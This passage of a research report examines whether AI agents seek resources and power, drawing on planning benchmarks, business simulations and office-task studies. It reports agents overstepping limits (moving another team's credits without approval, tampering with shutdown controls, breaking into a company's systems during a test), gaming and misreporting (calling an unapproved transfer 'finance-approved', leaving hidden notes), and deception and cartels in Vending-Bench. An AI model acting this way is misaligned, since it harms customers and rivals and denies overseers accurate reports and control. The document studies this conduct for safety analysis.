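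This result supports the idea that longer and more varied goals require better prediction, which is one of the five conditions for instrumental convergence. But it provides little evidence about another condition, that the agent uses its predictions to choose actions. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal would also satisfy the theorem, since an observer could extract the probabilities from it, but an agent could look up an action without comparing future states. Similarly, a learned dispatching policy can reflect long-term consequences that its training took into account without predicting them again on the shop floor.

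The theorem also does not show that the agent seeks power, because it assumes that someone else supplies the goals. An agent that can accurately predict the effect of a larger budget could use that prediction to obtain one, to stay within its present budget or to explain to a manager what difference the extra money would make. The model also covers only the states in the environment. If the environment is ten machines, a perfect model of it contains nothing about budgets or off switches.

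Real workplaces also don't meet the theorem's assumptions. In *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation*, a review of adaptive control in manufacturing, Bahrpeyma and Reichelt (2026) point out that no part of a factory can observe all the rest, and that some important quantities, such as tool wear, often go unmeasured. New products and aging machines also change the probabilities over time. Language models don't meet the condition on success either. GPT-5 failed every time on a third of the tasks near its time horizon, and the theorem guarantees nothing about an agent's model of a feasible goal that it never achieves. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect better world models as agents become more general, but it can't establish how good their world models are today.

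### How far ahead do language models plan?

*REALM-Bench* (Geng and Chang, 2025) proposes 11 planning problems that make foresight easier to test. They range from a campus tour to disaster relief that includes delivering medicine to two hospitals. Some include a disruption that forces the planner to revise the plan.

In one problem, friends have to collect a gift and some clothes, pick people up at an airport and reach a wedding by 3 p.m., and then a road closes. The planner can't work out which trips are affected unless it knows where each car is. Geng and Chang argue that language models struggle here because they are stateless, meaning they retain nothing from one call to the next. That is true of a model on its own, but a harness can add the cars' positions to every prompt, as Köhle and colleagues' software did with the plates in the simulated block factory.

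A Thanksgiving problem tests foresight more directly. The turkey needs four hours in the oven, someone has to stay home while it cooks, and dinner is at 6 p.m. The father is due to land in Boston at 1 p.m. and can rent a car, so he can wait for his daughter, who lands at 2:30. But his flight leaves San Francisco late, and his new arrival time is known by his scheduled departure time, hours before 1 p.m. Geng and Chang say that systems based on language models fail to use this warning and react only at the original arrival time.

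Suppose the flight is three hours late. If the planner acts on the news in the morning, the mother can put the turkey in the oven at 9:30, take it out at 1:30 and reach the airport, an hour away, as her daughter lands. If the planner waits until 1 p.m. and the turkey isn't yet in the oven, the mother has to start cooking by 2 and can't leave. The daughter has to wait for her brother, who gets home at 3 and can't reach the airport before 4. The early start is worthwhile only because the planner predicts a problem five hours later.

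Geng and Chang wrote when GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were among the leading models, so their observation may no longer hold. It may also partly reflect how the systems were built. An agent in a loop does nothing until an event triggers a call to the model. A program that triggered a call whenever a flight changed would remove one cause of late reactions, but the agent would still have to work out how a delayed flight affects the use of the oven.

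Newer models do take steps that help only later. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in some of its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would score its work. These submissions were useful mostly because the model could use the information afterward. This looks like planning with an instrumental subgoal, though over a single task. Alternatively, training may have rewarded similar tricks so often that the model repeats them without predicting the result. Researchers could test which explanation is right by making the information useless for the final score and checking whether the model stops collecting it.

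In METR's November update, models did poorly on two tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A good evaluation has to reveal something about models that researchers will test later, so designing one involves some prediction. The models may have failed for other reasons, such as poor taste in research questions, but their failure is a reason not to assume that success on week-long programming tasks carries over to open-ended plans. In the Beer Game, models often failed to account even for deliveries already on the way.

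*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning. Models such as GPT-5.5 reached 50% reliability on questions that take people about three minutes, and this time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. It is still far shorter than the horizons METR measures when agents can reason in writing and use tools. A plan that would take a person hours to work out is therefore likely to leave traces in the agent's reasoning, notes or tool calls. But the traces may be incomplete, and a model may not need to write out a relevant thought that takes a person only a few seconds, such as "more access would help with this".

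### When the model of the factory is outside the agent

Factories can use a simulator to look ahead instead of relying on the language model. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt note that a breakdown requires a decision within seconds, while a good decision takes account of its effects hours later. This leaves little time for lookahead when it is most needed. A simulator can calculate a decision's effects much faster than a language model could reason through them.

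Language models that pick each job directly tend to favor whatever looks best at the moment. To correct this, ReflecSched, which Cao and Yuan introduced in 2025, simulates possible continuations before a decision, using simple dispatching rules over several horizons from short to long. The language model compares the results and writes a short summary of what worked, which the system adds to the prompt for the decision.

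The three-job example shows why the different horizons matter. At hour 3, job B is done and the machine can start A or C. A two-hour lookahead shows no difference between them, because nothing is late by hour 5 either way. A six-hour lookahead shows 5 hours of tardiness if A goes first and 4 if C does. A summary of these simulations might be that the long job should go last, because delaying it makes only one order late. ReflecSched is designed to shorten the overall schedule rather than reduce tardiness, but it uses the simulations in the same way.

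ReflecSched beat direct picking on all four benchmarks in Cao and colleagues' comparison, which is fairly good evidence that simulated futures improve the model's choices. However, any sensible scheduling advice might have helped. An experimenter could check by swapping in a summary from a different problem. If the model relies on predictions about the current problem, the swap should remove most of the benefit.

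Digital twins can answer a wider range of questions. In *Designing Multi-LLM-Agent Systems for Material Flow Simulation in Production Systems*, Korth, Benfer and Lanza (2026) connected agents to a simulation of a production system with machines, buffers, conveyors, transporters and workers. The agents can load new settings, such as buffer sizes or production schedules, and read results such as throughput and how busy each machine is.

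The work follows a German engineering guideline for simulation studies. A planner agent interprets the user's question and assigns tasks, a system analyst gathers information about the factory, a data agent prepares the inputs, and a simulation agent runs the simulation. No agent can change this order, and an agent without a task passes control to the next. In early trials, agents tended to get confused when given the full history, and attempted other agents' tasks when given only the latest query. Korth and colleagues therefore keep a central record of the factory, the question and all previous results, and give each agent the parts it needs. This partly solves the problem of statelessness that Geng and Chang describe.

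They tested the system on 30 questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It completed significantly more of them than a single agent with all the tools, although the single agent was 32% faster. But answering a question about a digital twin doesn't always require a prediction or a comparison of simulated futures. One question was whether the bicycle line is a flow shop, which an agent can look up. Another was which order of new jobs would minimize total completion time, and the expected answer was a call to a ready-made scheduling function.

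### Does an agent with a simulator plan over world states?

Suppose an agent tests two shift plans in a digital twin, sees that one makes a buffer overflow by the afternoon, and chooses the other. A manager who did the same would be planning, even if she couldn't have predicted the overflow herself. The agent is planning in the same sense if its choice depends on the simulator's prediction, as was the earlier agent that ran the solver with and without each machine. A language model can also propose combinations of settings that no engineer has listed, so it may search more widely than an analyst who has to write each scenario by hand.

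One objection is that the simulator models very little of the world. Korth and colleagues' digital twin can predict how a faster machine would change throughput, but not whether the manager of the next hall would agree to lend one or what that hall would lose. If the agent also has an email account, it can take actions that the simulator doesn't model. Giving the agent more tools increases the range of actions it can take but leaves the simulator unchanged, and a longer run only simulates the same machines over more days.

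The agent and simulator together can therefore count as a world-state planner, but only for the actions and states that the simulator represents. Within those limits, the combined system can plan much further ahead and more reliably than the language model alone. For everything else, such as people's reactions and the agent's own permissions, it still depends on the language model's predictions, and the evidence that those extend far ahead is weak so far. So a system can have a wide action space, a long horizon and an excellent predictive model, and still lack predictions for the actions that would gain it power.

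Most simulators also leave out the agent, just as the three-job model leaves out the solver. A digital twin of the factory has no variable for whether the scheduling software is running or how much it may spend.

A simulator can close this gap by representing the agent's decisions without representing the agent itself. If the three jobs arrive every shift and 60 shifts remain, a simulation run with the agent's schedule would show 4 hours of tardiness per shift, or 240 in total. A second run, in which the factory switches the agent off and goes back to "earliest due time first", would show 5 hours per shift, or 300 in total. Switching off the agent is therefore predicted to add 60 hours of tardiness.

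To act on that number, the agent would have to recognize that the scheduling policy in the simulation is its own, and it would need an action that affects whether it stays on. It wouldn't need to think of the comparison itself, because a manager deciding whether to renew the software might well ask the agent to run it, which would put the result in the agent's prompt.

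## Do agents with business goals seek resources, control or their own continuation?

Business simulations give agents chances to gain money and influence, so researchers can see which ones they take. The best known is Vending-Bench 2, from the startup Andon Labs.

### A year with a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. Its score is the money in its bank account at the end. It has to find suppliers, negotiate prices, keep the machine stocked and handle customer complaints. This version added suppliers who work against the agent, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by the research institute Epoch AI. A single run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. The agent is told to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance" over the year,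 as quoted in Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

In a competitive version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods, send money and report each other to the management. TechFeed reports that each agent knows the others are AI systems but not which model runs which machine, because the agents use human names.

Money is the agent's goal in this simulation, so a high balance is not evidence of instrumental convergence. More relevant evidence is what the agent acquires while pursuing money, such as control over a rival's supplies or an agreement that keeps prices up. The simulation provides little evidence about whether agents seek their own continuation, because the agent cannot extend the simulated year.

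### What the Claude models did

Anthropic's Claude models have the longest published record on this test. The table shows average balances in runs without competitors and price-fixing in the Arena.

| Model, with the month of the test in 2026 | Average final balance | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | $8,018 | Recruited all three rivals |
| Opus 4.8, May | Well below Opus 4.7's $10,937 | Some, but less often than earlier models |
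| Fable 5, June | Below Opus 4.7's | Started every cartel in five Arena runs |
| Opus 5, July | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
| Opus 5.5, September | $9,235 | None in four games |

Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund for an expired chocolate bar and then decided not to send it. It falsely told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, and got a 40% discount. In the Arena, it persuaded its rivals to charge $2.50 for most items and $3.00 for water. According to Claude World, it also sent rivals to expensive suppliers while keeping its own good ones secret. Hiding a good supplier earns nothing that day and can raise profit only by affecting what rivals can charge later, so it is a better candidate for an instrumental subgoal than the unpaid refund.

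Most of this conduct disappeared with Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that earlier Claude models had lied about refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices, and that only the price-fixing remained. But Opus 4.8 was much worse at running the business. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.8 was somewhat easier to mislead than Opus 4.7 in several kinds of agent work, for example with instructions planted in the text it reads.

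It is therefore hard to know how much of the improvement came from restraint. An agent that can't keep its own shelves full can't make a rival depend on it for stock, even if it tends to seek that kind of control. Andon Labs got much better results from Opus 4.8 by reducing how much it reasoned, probably because the agent then filled its context window less often and forgot less. Comparing its conduct at the two reasoning settings would help to separate restraint from incompetence.

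Fable 5 partly returned to the earlier behaviour. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes its reasoning from one run, in which it planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer in "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In other Andon Labs business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still occur in about one comparison in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. However, the share of its emails about coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's, so the extra volume explains only part of the gap.

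Opus 5 had a high balance and the widest range of misconduct. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 truces with rivals, while its competitors broke two and one, and that it paid only $8.54 in refunds. According to TechFeed, it also offered rivals wholesale discounts that depended on the retail prices they charged. This was an attempt to control another business through its supplies. Opus 5 finished the July round with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

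Two months later, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the true one was in the model's context or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

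The most profitable agents in this simulation did not lie and collude the most, as they should have if misconduct were simply the best way to make money. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average balance, $15,515, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428, and it did lie to suppliers. The instrumental convergence argument depends on misconduct being part of the best plan, and Astra's result suggests that good purchasing and pricing can be worth more. A weaker agent might still gain from lying, and gain more than a stronger one would.

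### How much do the prompt and the game explain?

Gay Pages SA's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), a reprinted news report, gives the obvious explanation for Opus 4.6's conduct, which is that it followed instructions to do whatever it takes. That phrase reads like permission, especially in a prompt that sets no limits. Opus 4.8 reasoned in much the same way that the simulation let agents message each other about prices and that no known rule prohibited coordination. It then agreed to a deal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%.

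The prompt's wording can't be the whole explanation, because models that played the same benchmark behaved very differently. Opus 5 took part in cartels in every Arena game, while Opus 5.5 took part in none. They faced different opponents, which matters because price-fixing takes at least two agents, but Opus 5.5 rejected the idea in its own reasoning. The prompt may be necessary for the misconduct but not sufficient. Andon Labs could test whether it is necessary by running the same model through the same year and telling it to earn as much as it can within the law.

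The models also often recognize that they are in a simulation. Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time", and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. People who bluff at poker don't necessarily lie to their suppliers, and a model might also treat a game differently from real business. If so, the Arena tests skill at a ruthless game and provides little evidence of how honest a model would be at work.

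This defense has two problems. First, recognizing the simulation doesn't reliably change a model's standards. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical "even in a simulation" and later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". Second, a purchasing agent sees much the same emails, price lists and tool results in a real hospital as in a simulation. If it is honest only when it believes that real people are affected, the hospital depends on it to judge this correctly every time.

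An agent's reasons for behaving well matter too. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it seemed to do so to avoid a penalty, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave ethical reasons. Fable 5 colluded and lied but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect more than misconduct that does the most harm. In the rough formula for an attempt at gaining power, such an agent would have a strong aversion to failure and few inhibitions about the steps it takes. It would behave well where auditors check, so a company would have to keep auditing it.

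### A shortfall in the cloud budget

A test of ordinary office work, with clear rules and little drama, avoids some of these problems. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes seven such tasks for agents that work through the command line. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut. The agent learns about both from the policies, logs and tools it finds, and the prompt never suggests the shortcut.

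The budget task is the closest to operations work. In it, a cloud service is about to slow down because its team has run short of credits. The agent is supposed to scale services down, request an extension and record the decision, but it can also move credits from another team without the finance department's required approval. A hospital equivalent would be a purchasing agent that covers a shortage of gloves with another ward's money without approval.

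In the quota task, the agent has to submit a computing job before a deadline. It should use its assigned account and request more capacity or a higher priority if needed, but it could instead use someone else's account, which has greater privileges. A scheduling agent would face the same choice if it could book a machine under a supervisor's login.

The other tasks offer these shortcuts:

- moving tokens from a restricted reserve so that a ledger passes its audit
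- overriding maintenance controls to continue a software release
- disabling cost controls that are about to end a training run
- tampering with shutdown controls to keep a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) available for an analysis
- leaving hidden notes for later sessions while handling support tickets

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran every task in eight variants, with ten models and three repetitions, producing 1,680 samples. A program checked the computer's final state to determine whether the agent had finished the task and whether it had used the shortcut. The agents used the shortcut in 86 samples, or 5.1%.

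Readers can work out how many of the 86 cases came from each variant using the published differences between variants. Each variant had 210 samples.

| Variant | Shortcut | Official procedure | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Forbidden | Works | 4 |
| Monitored | Forbidden | Works | 6 |
| Vague policy | Unclear | Works | 14 |
| Critical stakes | Forbidden | Works | 4 |
| Critical stakes with existential language | Forbidden | Works | 3 |
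| Permitted | Allowed | Works | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | Allowed | Works | 1 |
| Blocked | Forbidden | Cannot succeed | 37 |

Eighteen of the 86 cases broke no rule, because the policy allowed the shortcut. Agents used the shortcut in only 17 of 840 samples (2.0%) where the policy clearly forbade it and the official procedure worked. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%, while stressing the stakes had no comparable effect.

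Agents also responded to whether the shortcut was useful. When policy allowed it, 17 agents took it if it helped with the task, compared with one if it didn't. This is some of the better evidence that models respond to what an action will achieve. Monitoring didn't reduce the rate, but with four cases at baseline there was almost no room for a reduction, so this is weak evidence against the idea that models avoid what others can detect.

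### Which models, and why?

Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro account for 57 of the 86 cases, or 66.3%. They used the shortcut in 17.3% and 16.7% of their samples, respectively, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. The other eight models together used it in 2.2% of their samples.

Opus 4.6, which organized the vending cartel, has a clean record here, and that is a strong reason not to treat power-seeking as a fixed trait of a model. It had just as much opportunity to take another team's credits, but it also had a written policy and an official procedure, and it wasn't told to do whatever it takes. Any of these could explain the difference.

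In the blocked version of the budget task, GLM-5.1, a Chinese open model, scaled services down as far as it safely could and was still 500 credits short. It then took the 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished. A manager should want GPT-5.5's response, although a benchmark that scores only completed tasks would count it as a failure.

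Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also reviewed the records of all 86 cases, with a model's help, and found that in 83 the agent clearly took a shortcut to complete the task. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document stating the limit before breaking or bypassing that limit. Some agents also misreported what they had done. One Gemini Flash run described its unauthorized transfer as "finance-approved", which would mislead a manager whether or not the model meant to deceive.

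In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, the agents used the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked samples. Reminding them of the policy, stating the limit in the prompt, and giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck each reduced this to 4 of 18. The samples are small, but the last change is easy for companies to adopt and may prevent much of the shortcut use. Most of the remaining cases came from the budget task, where a single transfer still solved the problem.

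The number of cases varied between tasks in ways that a general drive for resources wouldn't predict. The budget, maintenance and virtual machine tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases. The quota task also offered extra resources, but it and three other tasks together produced the remaining 13. Using someone else's account may look more like wrongdoing than moving credits between teams, or the models may have found it harder.

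Evidence of self-preservation is weaker still. In the virtual machine task, agents tampered with shutdown controls fairly often, but they needed the machine to finish an analysis, which is enough to explain the tampering. Another task involves a training run, but the system being trained is not the agent itself. The hidden notes come closest to extending the agent's own influence beyond its session, but that task is one of the four that produced few cases. The tasks are also short, so an agent that valued its continued operation over months would have had little chance to show it.

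### When a target conflicts with a rule

Other tests have found much more misconduct by applying more pressure. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite two examples. PropensityBench puts agents under operational pressure and gives them simulated dangerous tools, and its developers found that the agents often chose the high-risk tools. In Anthropic's experiments on "agentic misalignment", models in a fictional company resorted to extortion and leaked information.

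In the office tasks, by contrast, critical stakes made no difference. One possible reason is that a staged crisis resembles a familiar kind of story, and models follow the usual plot. Mia Hopman and colleagues, whose work Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe as the closest to their own, likewise found little scheming in realistic settings, and found that models were very sensitive to short prompt passages encouraging them to act independently. The studies count different things, so their rates are not comparable. Which findings are most relevant to a hospital depends on which kind of test its own instructions resemble. A prompt that tells a purchasing agent to secure supplies at any cost is closer to the staged crises than its author may realize.

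The most serious known case arose from a narrow task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. Gaining access to another company's computers was a means to do well on the test.

### Does reinforcement learning make it more likely?

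Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of agents seeking resources, control or their own continuation, because it rewards a model for results. Claude World quotes Andon Labs' concern about models that move from training as helpful assistants to training that rewards them for reaching goals. To test whether this training has that effect, researchers need versions of one model from before, during and after it. Developers rarely release these versions, but they are available for OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model.

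Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave 16 saved versions of the model the same 76 prompts about evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behavior, pretending to be aligned, and deception. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how strongly it expressed this kind of reasoning, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as a case.

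The first version was trained on example answers, and 25.0% of its answers counted as cases. The rate rose to 38.2% after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The developers then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming. The rate peaked at 46.1% after 200 steps and fell to 11.8% in the final version. Between the first version and the last, 13 prompts stopped producing a case and three started to. The rate for a larger version of the model also fell overall, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

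This is fairly good evidence that more reinforcement learning does not always bring more power-seeking talk. The size of the decline is less certain. The average score fell by about a quarter, from 0.303 to 0.224, while the rate fell by more than half, so part of the drop came from answers that moved just below the threshold. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of answers at the peak and 88% at the end. Alparslan and colleagues therefore trust the direction of the change more than the rates.

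The answers also had a maximum length of 1,024, presumably in tokens (words or pieces of words). If later versions reasoned for longer before answering, the limit would have cut off more of their answers, which could have lowered the rate. Counting each version's unfinished answers would show whether this happened.

Even a reliable version of this test could not show what the model would do. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a high score shows that a certain kind of reasoning appeared in the output, not that the model has a corresponding goal or would behave the same way elsewhere. A model asked how a system might avoid shutdown may write a good answer because it can describe a goal it doesn't have. A low score wouldn't guarantee that the model would behave well, either.

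The type of training also limits the conclusion. A mathematics problem has no suppliers to mislead and no budget to raid, so training on it never rewards those actions. If a developer trained a model on thousands of simulated businesses and scored only the final balance, the training would reward deception that raised the balance. The OLMo-3 results don't show how such a model would behave.

### Planning, imitation, ambiguity or habit?

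Philosophical objections to instrumental convergence mostly concern what a rational agent would pursue, but these experiments also raise the question of why an agent acted as it did. An agent that takes another team's credits may have predicted the result and chosen it. It may also have copied what people do in similar stories, misread what it was allowed to do, or repeated a move that its training had rewarded.

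Ambiguous instructions explain much of this behavior. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that earlier experiments found frequent resistance to shutdown in a simple mathematics setting, and that a later analysis attributed much of it to unclear instructions. In their own test, a vague policy raised the number of cases from 4 to 14. The effect of a simple reminder on the Gemini models also suggests that ambiguity plays a role. But ambiguity can't explain most of the 37 cases in the blocked variant, where the policy was clear and the agents had usually opened it.

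Imitation fits the vending machine results better than the office results. Cutthroat shopkeepers and secret cartels are common in fiction and business journalism, and a model that treats its task as a game could copy them. If the office agents were also copying dramatic stories, they should have taken more shortcuts when told the stakes were critical, but they didn't. It is hard to rule out that they were instead copying ordinary employees, who often try the official procedure, find it broken and work around it.

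A habit from training, such as trying the next tool whenever one fails, would produce almost the same behavior. A habit can also continue without fresh planning. Andon Labs found that Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes, which it could then follow for the rest of the year without predicting anything.

The agents took few useless shortcuts, but this doesn't show that they were planning rather than acting from habit, because the official procedure also worked in that variant and they had no need to try anything else. The experiment lacks a variant in which the official procedure is blocked and the shortcut is useless. For example, the team could be 500 credits short, with the service slowing down unless it gets all 500, while the other team has only 200. An agent that compares outcomes should leave the 200 alone and report the shortfall, while one with a habit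 of trying the next tool would probably transfer them.

The strongest signs of planning come from the Arena. A dependent customer or a discount tied to retail prices pays off only over time and through another agent's choices, so these schemes are closer to world-state planning than a quick transfer of credits is. Still, a written scheme may not drive the agent's behavior. The dates of Opus 5's broken truces could be a better test. For example, a truce might earn an agent $30 a day, while undercutting the rival earns $50 on the first day and, because a price war follows, $20 each day after. With ten days left, keeping the truce throughout earns $300, breaking it at once earns $230, and breaking it on the last day earns $320. An agent that plans ahead should therefore keep its truces for most of the year and break them near the end, perhaps a little earlier if it expects its rival to do the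 same. If the 11 breaks are spread evenly over the year, they look more like a habit of taking immediate sales.

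## How far do permissions, human approval and law limit what these agents can plan?

A hospital or factory can limit what an agent can do, how long it runs, what goals people give it and what information it considers. These limits affect different conditions on the list of five, so a manager who picks the wrong one may not remove the agent's incentive to gather resources.

### Which limits remove which conditions?

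One example is a hospital agent whose job is to shorten the time emergency patients wait for a bed. It can read the bed board, write to the wards and hold beds empty for patients who have not arrived. Holding four surgical beds every night would improve its results but make people waiting for operations wait longer. The factory example is the scheduling agent described earlier, which can claim a second machine. Doing so adds 6 hours of lateness once and saves 4 hours in every shift.

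| Limit | Hospital agent | Factory agent | Effect on the five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Proposes beds but cannot hold them | Reorders jobs but cannot claim a machine | Removes actions that reach resources |
| How long it runs | Stops at the end of the shift | Stops at the end of the shift | Removes none by itself |
| What people ask of it | Place the nine patients now waiting | Minimize lateness in this shift only | Removes the long horizon |
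| What it considers | Tonight's patients and free beds | This shift's jobs | Weakens the predictive model |

Stopping the agent after each shift does little, because a claimed machine keeps saving time while the agent is off. Making the claim expire works better. If the machine goes back after every shift, and each new claim takes 6 hours and saves only 4, the agent should decline to claim it however far ahead it looks. Expiry is weaker in the hospital case, because the agent can renew a hold that lapses at midnight without losing anything. For expiry to limit the agent there, someone else would have to agree to each renewal.

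Restricting information is also a weak limit. A language model that is shown only tonight's patients can still predict from its training that more will come tomorrow. Permissions are a more dependable limit, as long as software outside the model enforces them, but they have to cover indirect routes, because an agent that can't hold a bed may still persuade a ward manager to hold one. Tight permissions can also leave an agent with no approved way to finish its task, and agents in the office tests took most of their shortcuts in that situation.

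Permissions, human approval and law do not stop the agent from choosing actions based on their predicted outcomes. A hospital could prevent that with a fixed rule, such as giving each free bed to the suitable patient who has waited longest, but it would lose most of the benefit of having an agent.

### A hospital design that limits actions and extends memory

*When OpenClaw Meets Hospital* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, March 2026) proposes an architecture for hospital agents that combines tight permissions with a long memory. The architecture builds on OpenClaw, an open-source framework whose agents keep a memory between sessions and can start tasks on a schedule, without a user's request.

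The design has four main parts. Each agent works in a restricted execution environment, where the operating system enforces permissions that depend on whether the agent serves a patient, a doctor or other staff. It acts through a library of "skills", routines the hospital has checked in advance, such as collecting vital signs. Agents coordinate by writing to shared documents and responding to each other's changes, instead of messaging each other. A paged memory arranges each patient's record as a tree, with a short summary at every branch, so an agent can read the summaries and open only the pages it needs.

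The restricted environment and the skill library limit the actions the agent can take, but the schedule and the memory let it run for longer and consider more. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent reviews years of records every week or month, notices a slow decline in kidney function and starts a process that leads to a referral. This would benefit the patient, and it requires looking well ahead. The agents can also combine skills in ways that nobody planned. Yang and colleagues consider this essential, because hospital software with fixed functions can't handle unusual cases.

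The shared documents make an agent's action space harder to measure. A patient's agent has no tool for booking appointments, but it can record a series of high blood pressure readings. The doctor's agent may then add a follow-up request, and a scheduling agent books the visit. To find out what an agent can cause, a hospital would have to consider what every reader of the shared documents can do.

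Yang and colleagues tested only the architecture's paged memory, and did not test it in a hospital. They used 300 questions about 100 de-identified patients from MIMIC-IV, the research database that also supplied the simulated hospital described earlier. They compared the memory with a standard search method that first narrowed the records by hospital admission. Both methods found about 88% of the relevant documents, but 78% of what the paged memory retrieved was relevant, compared with 35% for the standard search. On questions that spanned several admissions, the paged memory found 85% of the relevant documents and the standard search 70%.

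The same model, Kimi K2.5, navigated the records, wrote the answers, helped produce the correct answers and graded the results, so the grades may be biased. The researchers acknowledge that their results support claims about retrieval better than claims about safety enforcement or clinical use. So far, they have tested only the part of the design that lets an agent consider more, not the parts that restrain it.

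### What can a bed manager or planner check?

A person who approves an agent's proposals can catch some errors much more easily than others. A bed manager can see within seconds that a patient who needs isolation has a place on an open ward. The manager will find it far harder to see that a better plan exists, since nine patients and nine beds allow 362,880 assignments. A production planner has the same difficulty with schedules that are feasible but longer than necessary.

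A manager who approves actions one at a time can also miss a plan. Suppose the bed agent asks to hold one more surgical bed each weekday, always with a sensible reason. After two weeks it holds ten, although nobody approved a request for ten. The manager could catch this by keeping a running total. The spending cap in the Beer Game applied to all of an agent's orders together for the same reason.

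People also tend to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on how people monitor automated systems. It concluded that both experts and novices monitor less well when several tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix the problem. A bed manager who approves assignments while answering the phone has competing tasks of this kind. In medicine, *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled studies of software that advises clinicians and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Both reviews predate language-model agents, and neither measured bed management or factory scheduling, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

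A more reliable agent can make approval less useful. In an invented example, an agent proposes 60 bed assignments per shift, of which 2% are wrong, and the manager catches half of these, so an average of 0.6 errors per shift get through. A better agent makes a tenth as many errors, or about one every eight shifts. If the manager has relaxed and catches only one in ten, about 0.11 errors per shift get through. Patients are still better off, but almost all of the improvement comes from the agent. If that agent makes an unusual and harmful request, the manager will probably approve it.

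Automatic warnings could direct the manager's attention, but because harmful requests are rare, most warnings could be false. Suppose 2 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and a filter flags both of them along with 5% of the harmless ones. The manager sees about 52 warnings, of which 50 are false. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, address this problem in factories and utilities in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with how often the real problem occurs, because false alarms distract people and can lead to further errors.

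The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to work without it. They recommend training people to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. Similarly, a bed manager could occasionally phone a ward to check whether a bed the agent lists as free really is.

Research on language models in factories has not settled how to organize human oversight. In *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing*, Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim use "human in the loop" to mean continuous involvement in perception, decisions and control, which is far more than approving a finished schedule. They find that most existing approaches don't adequately handle human oversight or real-time checking of results. They propose combining human review, live factory data, a language model and formal verification, but they present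 this as a way to organize research, not as a validated framework.

Scoring an agent on results that depend on people following its advice can also reward it for slanting that advice. Suppose holding four surgical beds would save 10 hours of emergency waiting. The manager agrees 60% of the time if the agent describes the harm to surgical patients honestly, and 90% of the time if it plays down the harm. An agent scored on the hours it actually saves can expect 6 hours from the honest description and 9 from the slanted one. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, suggests judging advice by the results it would have if someone followed it. Both descriptions would then score 10, so slanting the advice would gain nothing. He adds that competition between developers could still favor systems whose advice is appealing rather than good.

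### Could bounded services do the work?

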